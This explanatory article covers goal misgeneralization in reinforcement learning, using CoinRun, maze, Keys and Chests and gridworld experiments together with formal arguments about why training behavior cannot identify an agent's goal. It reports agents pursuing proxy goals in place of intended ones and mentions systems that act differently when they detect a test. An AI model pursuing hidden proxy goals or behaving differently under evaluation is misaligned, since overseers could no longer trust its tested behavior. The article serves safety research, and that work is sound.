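# When intended and proxy goals produce the same training behavior: what that behavior can and cannot predict

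## The coin and cheese experiments

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system still acts capably in situations unlike those of its training, but toward a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when the designers rewarded exactly the right thing. If another goal calls for the same actions throughout training, the system earns the same reward whichever goal its behavior follows, and the difference appears only later. The standard demonstrations use two small video games, one with a coin and one with a piece of cheese.

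Both experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game's screen, and picks an action, such as jumping to the right. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In these games the policy is a neural network, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Every so often the game gives a reward, which is just a number, and no one writes into the network what the reward is for. The training method compares the reward that followed an action with an estimate of what the agent could expect at that point, then adjusts the weights to make actions that did better than expected more likely. After millions of steps, the policy earns a great deal of reward.

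### A game with the coin always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built at the AI company OpenAI to study a more ordinary problem. Agents of the time often mastered their training levels and then failed on new ones. CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated, which means a computer program builds each one, in this case from a number. The same number always gives the same level, and the supply is practically endless, so researchers can train an agent on one batch and test it on another. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

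In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are hazards, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. Only the coin brings a reward, and a level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, later included CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In the Procgen version, the agent receives a color image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. The generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles but always places the coin at the far right.

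Training also rewards speed, because it normally discounts later rewards. In CoinRun the discount factor is 0.999 per step, and a perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so the coin's reward of 10 counts for about 9.5 on a short level and about 6 on a long one. An agent therefore does best by heading right without delay and staying alive.

In CoinRun, the intended goal, which the designers reward in training and want the agent to pursue, is to reach the coin. An agent whose goal was to go right would play the same way on every level the generator makes. Going right is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behavior in training, but not everywhere. CoinRun was built to test agents on unseen levels, but this doesn't help distinguish the two goals because the coin is at the right-hand end of those levels too.

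Separating the intended goal from the proxy requires a different kind of level. The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. A distribution shift is a change in that range or those frequencies between training and later use. Levels with the coin somewhere in the middle involve a shift, but new levels from the same generator don't, however unfamiliar each one looks.

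### What happened when the coin moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) made that change in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. OpenAI's announcement of the original game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, gives an average of about 100 steps per play. At that rate, the agent played about two million times, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The team then tested it on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot.

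The agent mostly ignored the coin. It jumped the gaps, dodged the enemies and ran past the coin to the end of the level. Sometimes it bumped into the coin on the way and collected the reward, but often it missed. Koch and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to reach the far right end of the level. That description may be too specific, because in a later test the agent kept going through an end wall that the team had made passable.

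In 2022 the same team, Langosco, Koch and colleagues, published a revised version of the study as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a term that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had proposed. Here, saying that the agent has the goal of reaching the right-hand end means only that this description helps predict what the agent does. It leaves open whether anything inside the network represents the right-hand end, a coin or a goal of any sort.

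An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun will still collect it fairly often, because it has to pass the coin as it crosses the level from left to right, and on many levels the coin lies more or less in its path. The number of coins collected therefore reveals little about whether the agent pursues them. A better test would compare how often the agent misses visible coins with how often it misses invisible ones, which it can touch but which don't appear in its observations. The agent would collect invisible coins only by accident, so if it misses visible coins just as often, seeing the coin has no effect on where it goes.

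If the agent misses visible coins less often, the coin has some influence on its path, and the agent does more than run right. Such a baseline can detect this effect but does not show why the coin has it. In training, the agent always saw a coin just before the reward, so the network might have learned to respond to coins at close range while mostly running right. Or the coin might trigger some movement the agent makes at the end of a level, without drawing it toward the coin.

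### A replication with a different yardstick

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with the same amount of training. On 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins, their standard agent reached the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for their baseline. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be chance on that many levels.

This comparison differs from the invisible-coin comparison because Armstrong and colleagues used a separate, untrained policy as their baseline. That policy switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down, with no skill at avoiding hazards. The trained agent is skilled at avoiding them, so it survives longer, covers more of the level and bumps into more coins, even if seeing a coin has no effect on its behavior. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that better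 survival accounts for the whole gap. The 3.63-point gap therefore does not show whether seeing the coin influenced the agent's path. An invisible coin would remove this problem, because the same trained agent would play in both conditions. The scores also cannot be compared directly with those of the original study, which used a different baseline, as one of its authors confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues.

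The percentages also measure something different. Koch and colleagues separated runs in which the agent missed the coin and got to the end of the level from runs in which it died or got stuck before reaching either. The replication counts every run in which the agent doesn't get the coin as a miss. The remaining 41% of levels therefore can't all be attributed to the agent pursuing the wrong goal, since in some of them it reached neither the coin nor the end.

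The standard agent's 59.13% should be compared with the success rate of an agent trained to reach the coin, rather than with 100%. Armstrong and colleagues trained such an agent using their own method, which produced two candidate rewards from levels with moved coins and had a person choose between them. That agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent's rate is much closer to that of the policy that moves right at random.

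The agents' behavior on individual levels is at least as informative as the averages. On one level, the standard agent jumped over the coin, reached the right-hand wall and stayed there, jumping up and down, with the coin in view behind it. The agent trained for the coin turned back and took it. On another level, the coin lay just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left, where it was safe from them, although it could have taken the coin before they came near. This behavior makes sense if the policy has to get past the monsters, but not if it only has to reach the coin.

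Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat the phenomenon more generally in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and they also ran CoinRun themselves. Their website, which has the same title, shows videos of an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level and then tested with coins placed anywhere. The agent runs to the end, still dodging monsters and obstacles, and stays there until time runs out with a reward of zero. The group chose some of these videos for effect but posted randomly selected ones beside them.

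### The cheese in the corner

In the second game, the agent is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right through a maze, and the reward is a piece of cheese. In Procgen's ordinary version, the mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and the cheese can be anywhere. Koch and colleagues, following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, changed the training levels so that the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they then tested the agent on the ordinary mazes, it ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

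Koch and colleagues give no percentage for this result, but the maze design has two advantages over CoinRun. First, the algorithm that generates the mazes leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so a mouse heading for the corner gets the cheese by accident only if the cheese lies on its route. In a large maze, most squares do not. Second, the mouse has to find its way through a maze it has never seen, with turns in all four directions, so an agent that had only learned to press "right" could not produce this result.

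In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built a similar maze from scratch, with the cheese usually in the top left corner and a simple grid of markers in place of a picture. They scored the test runs twice, once by the reward for reaching the cheese and once by an imaginary reward for reaching the corner. When moved cheese was absent from training or too rare in it, standard training produced agents that did poorly by the cheese reward and well by the corner reward. This is better evidence than a count of misses, because a lost or confused agent would have done badly on both scores.

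### Neither a loss of skill nor a wrong reward

Most failures under a distribution shift, unlike these, are losses of capability. In a talk on the study, Langosco and colleagues show a CoinRun agent playing badly after they changed the contrast of the picture. Its skills do not carry over to the altered images, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, except by luck. Shah and colleagues got a similar result in a three-dimensional game when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the edge of the map.

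Goal misgeneralization requires a system to keep its skills in a new situation. Shah and colleagues also require that it be able to achieve the intended goal there, a condition the CoinRun team did not impose. A system that can't is better described as unable to do the task, whatever else it does well. Their provisional test of ability is whether a little extra training would bring out the behavior. The CoinRun agent might fail this test, because an agent that has only ever had to run right may never have learned to turn around. But in the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent trained to pursue the coin needed only 100,000 further steps on levels with moved coins, compared with the 200 million used to train the standard agent. This suggests that the agent already had most of the skills needed to fetch a coin from the middle of a level.

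Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification. If OpenAI had rewarded the agent for distance traveled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned full reward, and the mistake would lie in the reward. The actual game rewarded only getting the coin, so an agent that runs past it earns nothing under the same reward that trained it. In practice, one can tell the two faults apart by checking whether the unwanted behavior scores well, as it does when the reward is misspecified.

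Armstrong's post about the replication, *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly...*, treats the two faults as versions of one problem, because in both cases the designer has failed to get the intended goal across. This view has some merit, since "get the coin" and "go right" fit the agent's reward data equally well. But the remedies differ. A better reward could not have fixed CoinRun, because a reward for reaching the coin was already correct. The set of levels had to change, and the failure did become rarer when Koch and colleagues moved some of the coins during training.

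They also concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin when training never separated the coin from the end of the level. A human observer would have had much the same difficulty. After watching the finished agent clear every obstacle and take the coin on thousands of training levels, an observer could fairly have described it as an agent that gets coins. Another could have described it as an agent that goes right, which would have been nearer the truth, but only the test with the moved coin showed this. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict such outcomes from an agent's whole training history, which is more information than either observer had.

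## When two goals count as behaviorally indistinguishable

"Get the coin" and "go right" are loose phrases, and whether they call for the same play depends partly on how one spells them out. Researchers usually write a goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step an agent could take. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

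Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ is the reward for the second, and so on, and γ is the discount factor. A policy is optimal for a goal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Often several policies are optimal, for example when two routes to the same place are equally quick.

Two goals are behaviorally indistinguishable when their optimal policies match. The policies may match in every environment anyone could build, only in those where someone has observed the agent, or only in most of those. How much the match matters depends on which environments it covers.

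### Goals that differ only on paper

This is an old question in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to work out the reward function of an agent that already behaves optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, regardless of which actions are available, where those actions lead and how steeply the agent discounts future rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state's reward preserves this equivalence. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Choosing between equivalent functions is like choosing between dollars and cents, and Amin and Singh call the uncertainty about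 which one the agent has representational unidentifiability.

The added constant leaves the best behavior unchanged only if the agent keeps receiving it after its task ends. If CoinRun gave one extra point per step only during a level, an agent would score far more by waiting until time ran out than by taking the coin.

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, and for such rewards the only harmless changes are rescaling and adding a constant. A reward that depends on the move from one state to the next also allows potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Potential shaping adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′, where Φ gives every state a number and gives zero to states where the task is over. Over a whole run the bonuses cancel, except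 for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they cannot change which policy is best.

Suppose Φ increases toward the right end of a CoinRun level. The coin reward with this bonus rewards steps to the right and penalizes steps to the left, so it looks much like "go right". Yet it has the same optimal policies as the plain coin reward on every level, including levels with the coin in the middle. A reward function that favors rightward steps may therefore still express the goal of getting the coin.

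A constant reward function fits any behavior in any number of environments, because every policy is optimal when all states have the same reward. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition. They don't count mistakes about agents whose true reward is constant when judging whether an inference succeeded.

### Goals that agree only where someone has looked

The coin and the right-hand end are not equivalent in this strict sense, because a level with the coin in the middle separates them. Amin and Singh speak of experimental unidentifiability when the observed behavior is optimal under two reward functions that would call for different behavior somewhere else. If an observer sees an agent follow policy π in environment E, the reward functions consistent with that observation form the set

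K(E, π) = { R : (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a, and R_min ≤ R(s) ≤ R_max for every state s }

In this formula, R is a list with one reward per state. P_π and P_a are tables giving the probability of moving from each state to every state when the agent follows π or takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the return that π earns from each starting state. The first condition therefore requires that the agent cannot do better in any state by taking another action once and then returning to π. The second only keeps the rewards within a fixed range. Each further environment adds conditions of the same kind, and the remaining goals are those that satisfy all of them.

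Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent on a grid with walls. From every square, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit everything the agent does on this grid. With the walls in different places, the agent's behavior shows that y does have a reward. In another arrangement, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows how the two rewards compare. Amin and Singh then choose such environments systematically.

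Langosco and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to the same kind of ambiguity. Unlike an observer in inverse reinforcement learning, the designers of CoinRun knew the reward, but they could not tell from the training levels which of the consistent goals would describe the agent elsewhere. The set K also assumes exactly optimal behavior, which a trained network only approaches.

Even complete knowledge of a policy in one environment does not determine the agent's reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that try every action sometimes and better actions more often, so their choices also reveal how much better one action is than another. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up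 to 1, so n remain free. On a grid of 169 squares with four moves, the reward function has 676 numbers and the policy supplies 507, which leaves 169 free. Any reward function consistent with the policy is enough to imitate the agent in the same environment. Predicting its behavior in a changed environment requires the right one, and Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, can identify it up to a constant.

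Two goals can give the same expected reward in one environment and different rewards in another. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. One goal gives a reward of 1 for either room, and the other gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Both give 1 on average, so they favor the same choices. If the action now always leads to B, the first goal still gives 1, but the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues include this kind of change between goals in their catalog of reward transformations, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to the move from a training environment to a deployment environment with different dynamics.

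This ambiguity is not always harmful, and Skalse and colleagues give a criterion for when it is. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) be what we want to know. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). In CoinRun, let f(R) be optimal play on ordinary levels, where the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end produce the same data. If g(R) is optimal play on new levels from the same generator, the ambiguity is harmless because the two goals agree there too. If g(R) includes optimal play on levels where the coin has been moved, the data are insufficient, even with infinitely many ordinary levels.

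The two goals match exactly in CoinRun only if "go right" means a single reward for reaching the right-hand end. If it means a reward for each unit of distance covered, discounting makes early progress more valuable, so a route that starts fast and ends slowly could score higher than the route that reaches the coin soonest. The difference is probably slight on most levels.

### What scores and recordings leave out

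Two agents can behave identically throughout training even though they have different goals. They can also share a goal and behave differently, because a goal may have several optimal policies. Whether two goals count as behaviorally indistinguishable therefore depends on what an observer has compared.

Comparing scores is the crudest way to check whether two agents behave alike. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioral tests of AI agents, states formally that a metric fails to identify a property if two policies can get the same score but differ in that property. For example, two CoinRun agents that always collect the coin have the same success rate, even if one waits for monsters to pass and the other jumps over them. A recording of each agent's actions would show the difference.

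But a recording covers only the states the agent visited. Amin and Singh count a reward function as consistent with a recorded trajectory if at least one of its optimal policies takes the recorded actions in the visited states. That policy can take any actions in other states. Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and their estimate becomes reliable only for states that keep recurring.

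In CoinRun's ordinary training levels, the character is never to the right of a coin it has missed, so no amount of training data shows what the policy does with the coin behind it. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues saw jumping up and down at the right-hand wall was in this position.

If two networks were known to act the same way in every state they could encounter, which goal each one had would not matter for predicting their behavior. Training cannot establish that two networks agree in every such state.

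### A one-way test for a single level

For goal misgeneralization, it matters less whether an observer could tell two goals apart than whether training would ever correct an agent that pursued the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define their terms with this in mind. Write R for the intended goal, R̃ for the proxy goal and θ for a level, and let Opt(R, θ) be the set of all policies that are optimal for R in that level. The level is non-distinguishing if

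Opt(R̃, θ) ⊆ Opt(R, θ)

In words, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Now let Opt_C(R, θ) be the larger set of policies whose expected return under R is within C of the best, for some number C of zero or more. The level is possibly C-distinguishing, or distinguishing for short, if

Opt(R̃, θ) ⊈ Opt_C(R, θ)

which means that at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. With C = 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger C some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there costs a little but never more than C.

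These definitions treat the two goals differently because only the intended goal brings reward in training. Suppose walls cut the mouse off from the cheese but not from the corner. Every policy earns zero cheese reward, so every policy is optimal for the cheese, including those that head for the corner, and the level is non-distinguishing. If the goals swapped roles, the same level would be distinguishing, because a mouse that sits still is optimal for the cheese but not for the corner. If the walls instead cut off the corner but not the cheese, every policy is optimal for the corner, including those that avoid the cheese. That level is distinguishing, and training in it penalizes a mouse that ignores the cheese.

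Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a symmetric relation instead. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The maze with the walled-off cheese fails this condition, although training there could never correct a corner-seeking mouse. The symmetric relation is right for an observer who wants to infer a goal from optimal play, but stricter than necessary for a designer who wants to know whether the reward will eliminate a proxy. Friedl and colleagues are also stricter about how much the goals must diverge later. They say two goals diverge substantially only if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for the other goal does very badly by the training objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only one such policy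 to do badly.

A simple maze shows how much return a policy can lose by pursuing the proxy goal in a distinguishing level. The mouse starts in the open top row, two squares from the top left corner, and the cheese is three squares away in the other direction. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The mouse can reach the cheese on its third move, when the reward has been discounted twice, so the best possible return is 0.9² = 0.81. (For cheese d moves away, it is γ^(d−1).) The proxy goal gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the corner. A policy that goes to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy goal but gets no reward under the intended one. Its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible return, is 0.81.

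Another policy goes to the corner first and then fetches the cheese. It does equally well on the proxy goal, which gives no reward after the first visit. It reaches the cheese on the seventh move and receives a reward of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so its regret is only 0.28. The full definition includes the word "possibly" because some policies that are optimal for the proxy goal do badly in the level, but a given agent's policy may not be one of them. For C = 0.5, the level counts as distinguishing because of the mouse that stays in the corner, even though the other mouse's regret is below 0.5.

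How much reward the mouse loses by detouring through the corner depends heavily on the discount factor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.999, at which the detour reduces the discounted reward by about 0.004. A mouse with this habit would collect nearly the full reward, so training would put very little pressure on the habit. A mouse that stayed in the corner would still lose almost all of the reward.

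### Goals that agree in nearly all levels

A training set may contain a few distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their share α and assume the remaining levels are non-distinguishing. If α is one in a thousand and the corner-seeking mouse loses 0.81 on each of those levels, its average return is only about 0.0008 below the best. The two goals are still distinguishable in principle, since an observer who waited for those levels could tell them apart. But a training method that only comes close to the best average return may never remove so small a loss, which is why the group also studies methods that seek out levels with high regret.

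They sort the levels only approximately. They count every level with the cheese away from the corner as distinguishing the two goals, but randomly placed walls make the cheese unreachable in some of these levels.

The game Keys and Chests fits the definitions less well. In the original experiment, Langosco and colleagues put an agent in a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches, and touching a chest opens it and uses up one key. It is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent could do well by concentrating on them. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the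 game displays in the top right corner.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Unlike "go right" in CoinRun, this goal was never a perfect proxy for the reward, because an agent that collected keys and opened no chests would have earned nothing in training. Collecting keys correlates with reward because each chest takes a key to open, but the best order for collecting objects depends on whether the goal is collecting keys or opening chests.

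Suppose a mouse is in a corridor with one key two squares to its left, another key one square to its right, and two chests three and four squares to its right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan under the chest reward is to take the near key, open the nearer chest on move 3, go back for the other key, and open the second chest on move 14. The discounted return is about 1.06. Under a proxy goal that gives a reward of 0.9 for a key and 0.1 for a chest, the best plan is to take the near key, then the far one, and then open the chests on moves 9 and 10. That plan's return under the chest reward is about 0.82, and the loss of roughly 0.25 would give training a signal against it. With a discount factor of 0.999, which Langosco and colleagues also used, the same plan has a return of 1.983, against a best possible 1.987.

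Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, therefore call levels with three keys and ten chests only "approximately non-distinguishing". In these levels, a mouse pursuing the proxy goal collects keys too early but still eventually reaches the chests. In levels with ten keys and three chests, at least seven keys are useless, and fetching them requires long detours. Even these labels depend on the layout, since all the keys might lie along the best route to the chests. The group's program compares 21,600 orders of collection to find the best possible return in a single level. Because no single proxy reward was obviously the right one, the group measured the agents' preference for keys by the average number of keys they carried.

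Exact agreement in training is therefore not necessary for goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. In CoinRun, the ordinary levels contained no information that favored the coin over the right-hand end, whereas in Keys and Chests the reward weakly favored the intended goal, and the agent's failure shows that training did not make full use of that information. An argument that starts from identical training behavior therefore applies to CoinRun, but it needs further assumptions to apply to Keys and Chests.

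### More than two candidates

Behavior on CoinRun's ordinary levels also fits more than two goals. The coin is beside a wall at the end of the level, and the agent reaches them by moving right. An agent that plays well might be pursuing the coin, moving right, heading for a tall wall that faces left, or trying to reach the end of the level. Moving the coin separates the first goal from the other three but doesn't show which of those three best describes the agent. Making the end wall passable helped distinguish them, because the agent went straight through, whereas an agent heading for the wall should have stopped there.

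Many other reward functions fit the ordinary levels equally well. One could reward the coin on levels with monsters and the right-hand end on levels without them. Any function that matches the coin reward on the ordinary levels and takes arbitrary values elsewhere would also fit. Few people would expect a network to learn functions like these, and they are probably right. They have to base that expectation on what they believe about networks and training methods, because the recorded play fits these functions just as well.

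## The argument, premise by premise

Shah and colleagues explain goal misgeneralization with a simple model of learning. A neural network can compute a vast number of functions, one for each setting θ of its weights, and training looks for a setting that scores well on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well there but produce different behavior in later tests. Which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random initial weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to reach one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. In CoinRun, training could produce either an agent with θ₁, which goes for the coin, or one with θ₂, which runs right.

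That is how an unwanted policy can arise. Whether anyone could recognize it from its behavior in training is a separate question, because two agents can earn the same score in visibly different ways. The argument that nobody could recognize it starts from a stronger assumption than equal scores:

1. Policies A and B act identically in every training situation.
2. The evidence about an agent consists only of its behavior in those situations.
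3. An extrapolation rule turns evidence into a prediction, and the same evidence always gives the same prediction.
4. In at least one new situation, A and B act differently.
5. Therefore, the rule's prediction for that situation is wrong about at least one of them.

Suppose policy A fetches the coin wherever it is, and policy B runs to the right-hand end of the level. On ordinary levels the coin is at the right-hand end, so both policies clear the obstacles and finish at the coin. Their records are identical, so any rule that uses only the record makes the same prediction for both. If the coin is then moved to a ledge off the main route, A will take it and B will run past it, so the prediction will be wrong for at least one of them. Recording more ordinary levels or using a more sophisticated rule doesn't change this.

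*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a version for tests of language models that also covers agents whose actions are partly random. Let P_θ(D) be the probability that an agent of type θ produces the data D in a given test procedure, where D may be a full transcript or only a score. If P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D, no decision rule based on D can distinguish θ from θ′. Two agents can meet this condition without matching action for action. The paper focuses mainly on systems that behave differently when they detect a test, but the CoinRun problem arises even when an agent doesn't do this.

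### The odds before and after

Bayes' rule shows how much a record should change an observer's opinion:

Pr(proxy | record) / Pr(intended | record) = [Pr(record | proxy) / Pr(record | intended)] × [Pr(proxy) / Pr(intended)]

The left side is the odds that the agent pursues the proxy goal rather than the intended one, after the observer has seen the record. The last fraction is the odds before seeing it. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the record would be under each goal. If the record is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

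Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a CoinRun agent pursues the right-hand end of the level and 30% confident that it pursues the coin, so the odds are 7 to 3. The agent then plays an ordinary level perfectly. It would do so with either goal, so the observer multiplies the odds by 1. After a million such episodes, the observer is still 70% confident that the agent pursues the right-hand end.

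One level with the coin in the middle would provide more evidence. Suppose an agent that pursues the coin would get it 95% of the time, and an agent that runs right would bump into it half the time. A miss is then ten times as probable under the proxy goal (50% against 5%), which raises the probability of that goal from 70% to about 96%. If the agent gets the coin, the probability falls from 70% to only about 55%, since an agent that runs right might well have hit it by accident.

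The million episodes are still excellent evidence of skill. The figure of 70% stays fixed only because the observer had already ruled out everything except the two goals. Someone who had never seen the agent play might start with 7% on the right-hand end, 3% on the coin and 90% on an agent that fails most levels. A long run of successes all but eliminates the incompetent agent. This raises the probability of each goal about tenfold, to 70% and 30%, but leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

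The likelihood ratio also has to be exactly 1 or extremely close to it. If each episode were more probable under the intended goal by one part in 100,000, a million episodes would multiply the odds on the proxy by about 0.00005, and its probability would fall from 70% to roughly 0.01%. An observer could therefore, in principle, use a tiny difference in style to tell the two goals apart. But the observer would have to know how each kind of agent plays to within one part in 100,000, and nobody knows that about a trained network.

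### What does not follow

None of this makes the two goals equally probable. An observer who starts at 99% or 1% stays there, just as one who starts at 70% does. Splitting the credence evenly isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how finely one lists the candidates. *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah and colleagues includes a game, Monster Gridworld, in which an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against the monsters that chase it. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists three goals that would do about equally well in training: collect shields and apples, collect shields only while there are monsters, or collect exactly five shields and then apples. An even split gives each goal a third, but someone who thought of only two would give each a half on the same evidence. The post offers the guess that agents tend to learn whichever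 successful goal is simplest.

Predictions may still be right most of the time, because the conclusion is only that a rule errs about at least one of two policies, and one of them may be rare. Suppose 100 training runs differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance elements, and 95 of them produce an agent that runs to the right. The prediction "it will run to the right" is wrong about the other five agents but correct 95% of the time. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about causes. They write that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy goal that fits the training levels, but that the agent may not learn such a goal even when one exists.

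A and B differ in only some of their behavior. With the coin moved, both still jump the gaps and avoid the monsters, and if the coin blocks the only path, both collect it. An observer can predict all of this without knowing which goal the agent pursues. Santos-Grueiro likewise holds that behavioral tests can expose violations and put limits on how a system behaves within the tested range, even where they cannot identify what produces that behavior.

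### How well the premises hold

Taken literally, the first premise is false for almost any two trained networks, because they start from different weights and one will jump a little earlier than the other. These differences help an observer only if they are related to the difference in goals, and that depends on the exact proxy.

Langosco and colleagues mention a common model of imperfect agents in which the probability of a run is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, so better runs are more probable but bad ones still happen. Suppose "go right" means a reward that grows with distance and adds up to 10 over a whole level. An agent that dies halfway has earned 5 by that measure and nothing by the coin measure. Under this model, an agent with the distance goal is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to die halfway as at the start, while an agent with the coin goal is equally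 likely to do either. Where the agent dies would therefore help to show which goal fits better. If the proxy is instead a single reward for reaching the right-hand end, every run on an ordinary level earns the same under both goals, so failures can't help distinguish them. In either case, an agent that has mastered the game leaves few failures to study.

The training situations may also fail to match perfectly. CoinRun's generator never puts the coin anywhere but at the end, but a less tidy environment might do so now and then. If a share α of levels distinguishes the two goals, and an observer watches n levels drawn independently, the chance that none of them is a distinguishing level is

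(1 − α)ⁿ

With α at one in 100,000 and n at 100,000, the chance that the record contains no level that separates the goals is about 37%. With 300,000 levels, it falls to 5%. Repeat plays of a level do not add to n. An agent that plays 100,000 levels two million times in total still gives n = 100,000, whereas two million different levels would reduce the chance to about two in a billion. For a separating level to expose the proxy goal, the observer also has to notice it, and the agent must not collect the coin there by luck.

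Premise 2 allows only extrapolation from training behavior, a restriction nobody has to accept. Designers also know which network and training method they used, may have seen how similar agents turned out, and can examine the weights or run the agent on a new kind of level. Some of this evidence may still fail to distinguish A from B. If the same training setup can produce either policy depending on the random seed, knowing the setup helps an observer judge which policy is more common, but the forecast is the same whether the agent has policy A or B.

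A rule can also avoid a definite error by giving a probability or making no prediction, which the third premise permits. A forecast of "70% that it runs past the coin" is a sensible response to ignorance. But the rule still gives the same forecast for both policies, so a confident forecast that is right about A must be wrong about B.

That leaves premise 4. Two policies that differ in some situation may never encounter it, in which case the argument is sound but has no practical interest. However, an agent's own improvement can create a new situation, without anyone moving the coin. In Tree Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent is still bad at chopping, trees are plentiful and chopping faster always earns more reward, so its early experience fits both "chop sustainably"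 and "chop as fast as possible." Once it becomes good at chopping, it clears nearly all the trees and then gets almost no reward for a long period before it learns restraint.

### What an observer can infer and what training can correct

The numbered argument is about an observer trying to identify a finished policy. That is a different problem from training, which changes the policy in response to reward. The observer or the training method may have information that the other lacks or doesn't use.

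In Monster Gridworld, the reward contained the information needed to learn the intended goal, but the agent still learned the wrong one. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and -1 for colliding with a monster. A shield gives no reward, but if a monster hits an agent that carries one, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, but it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

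In training, this agent had eaten some apples for reward and had never received any reward for a shield. The reward data therefore distinguished wanting shields for their own sake from wanting them as protection. But an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in the short episodes, so training put little pressure on that preference. The agent ended up somewhere between "always prefers shields" and "prefers shields when there are monsters", and neither prediction would have been quite right.

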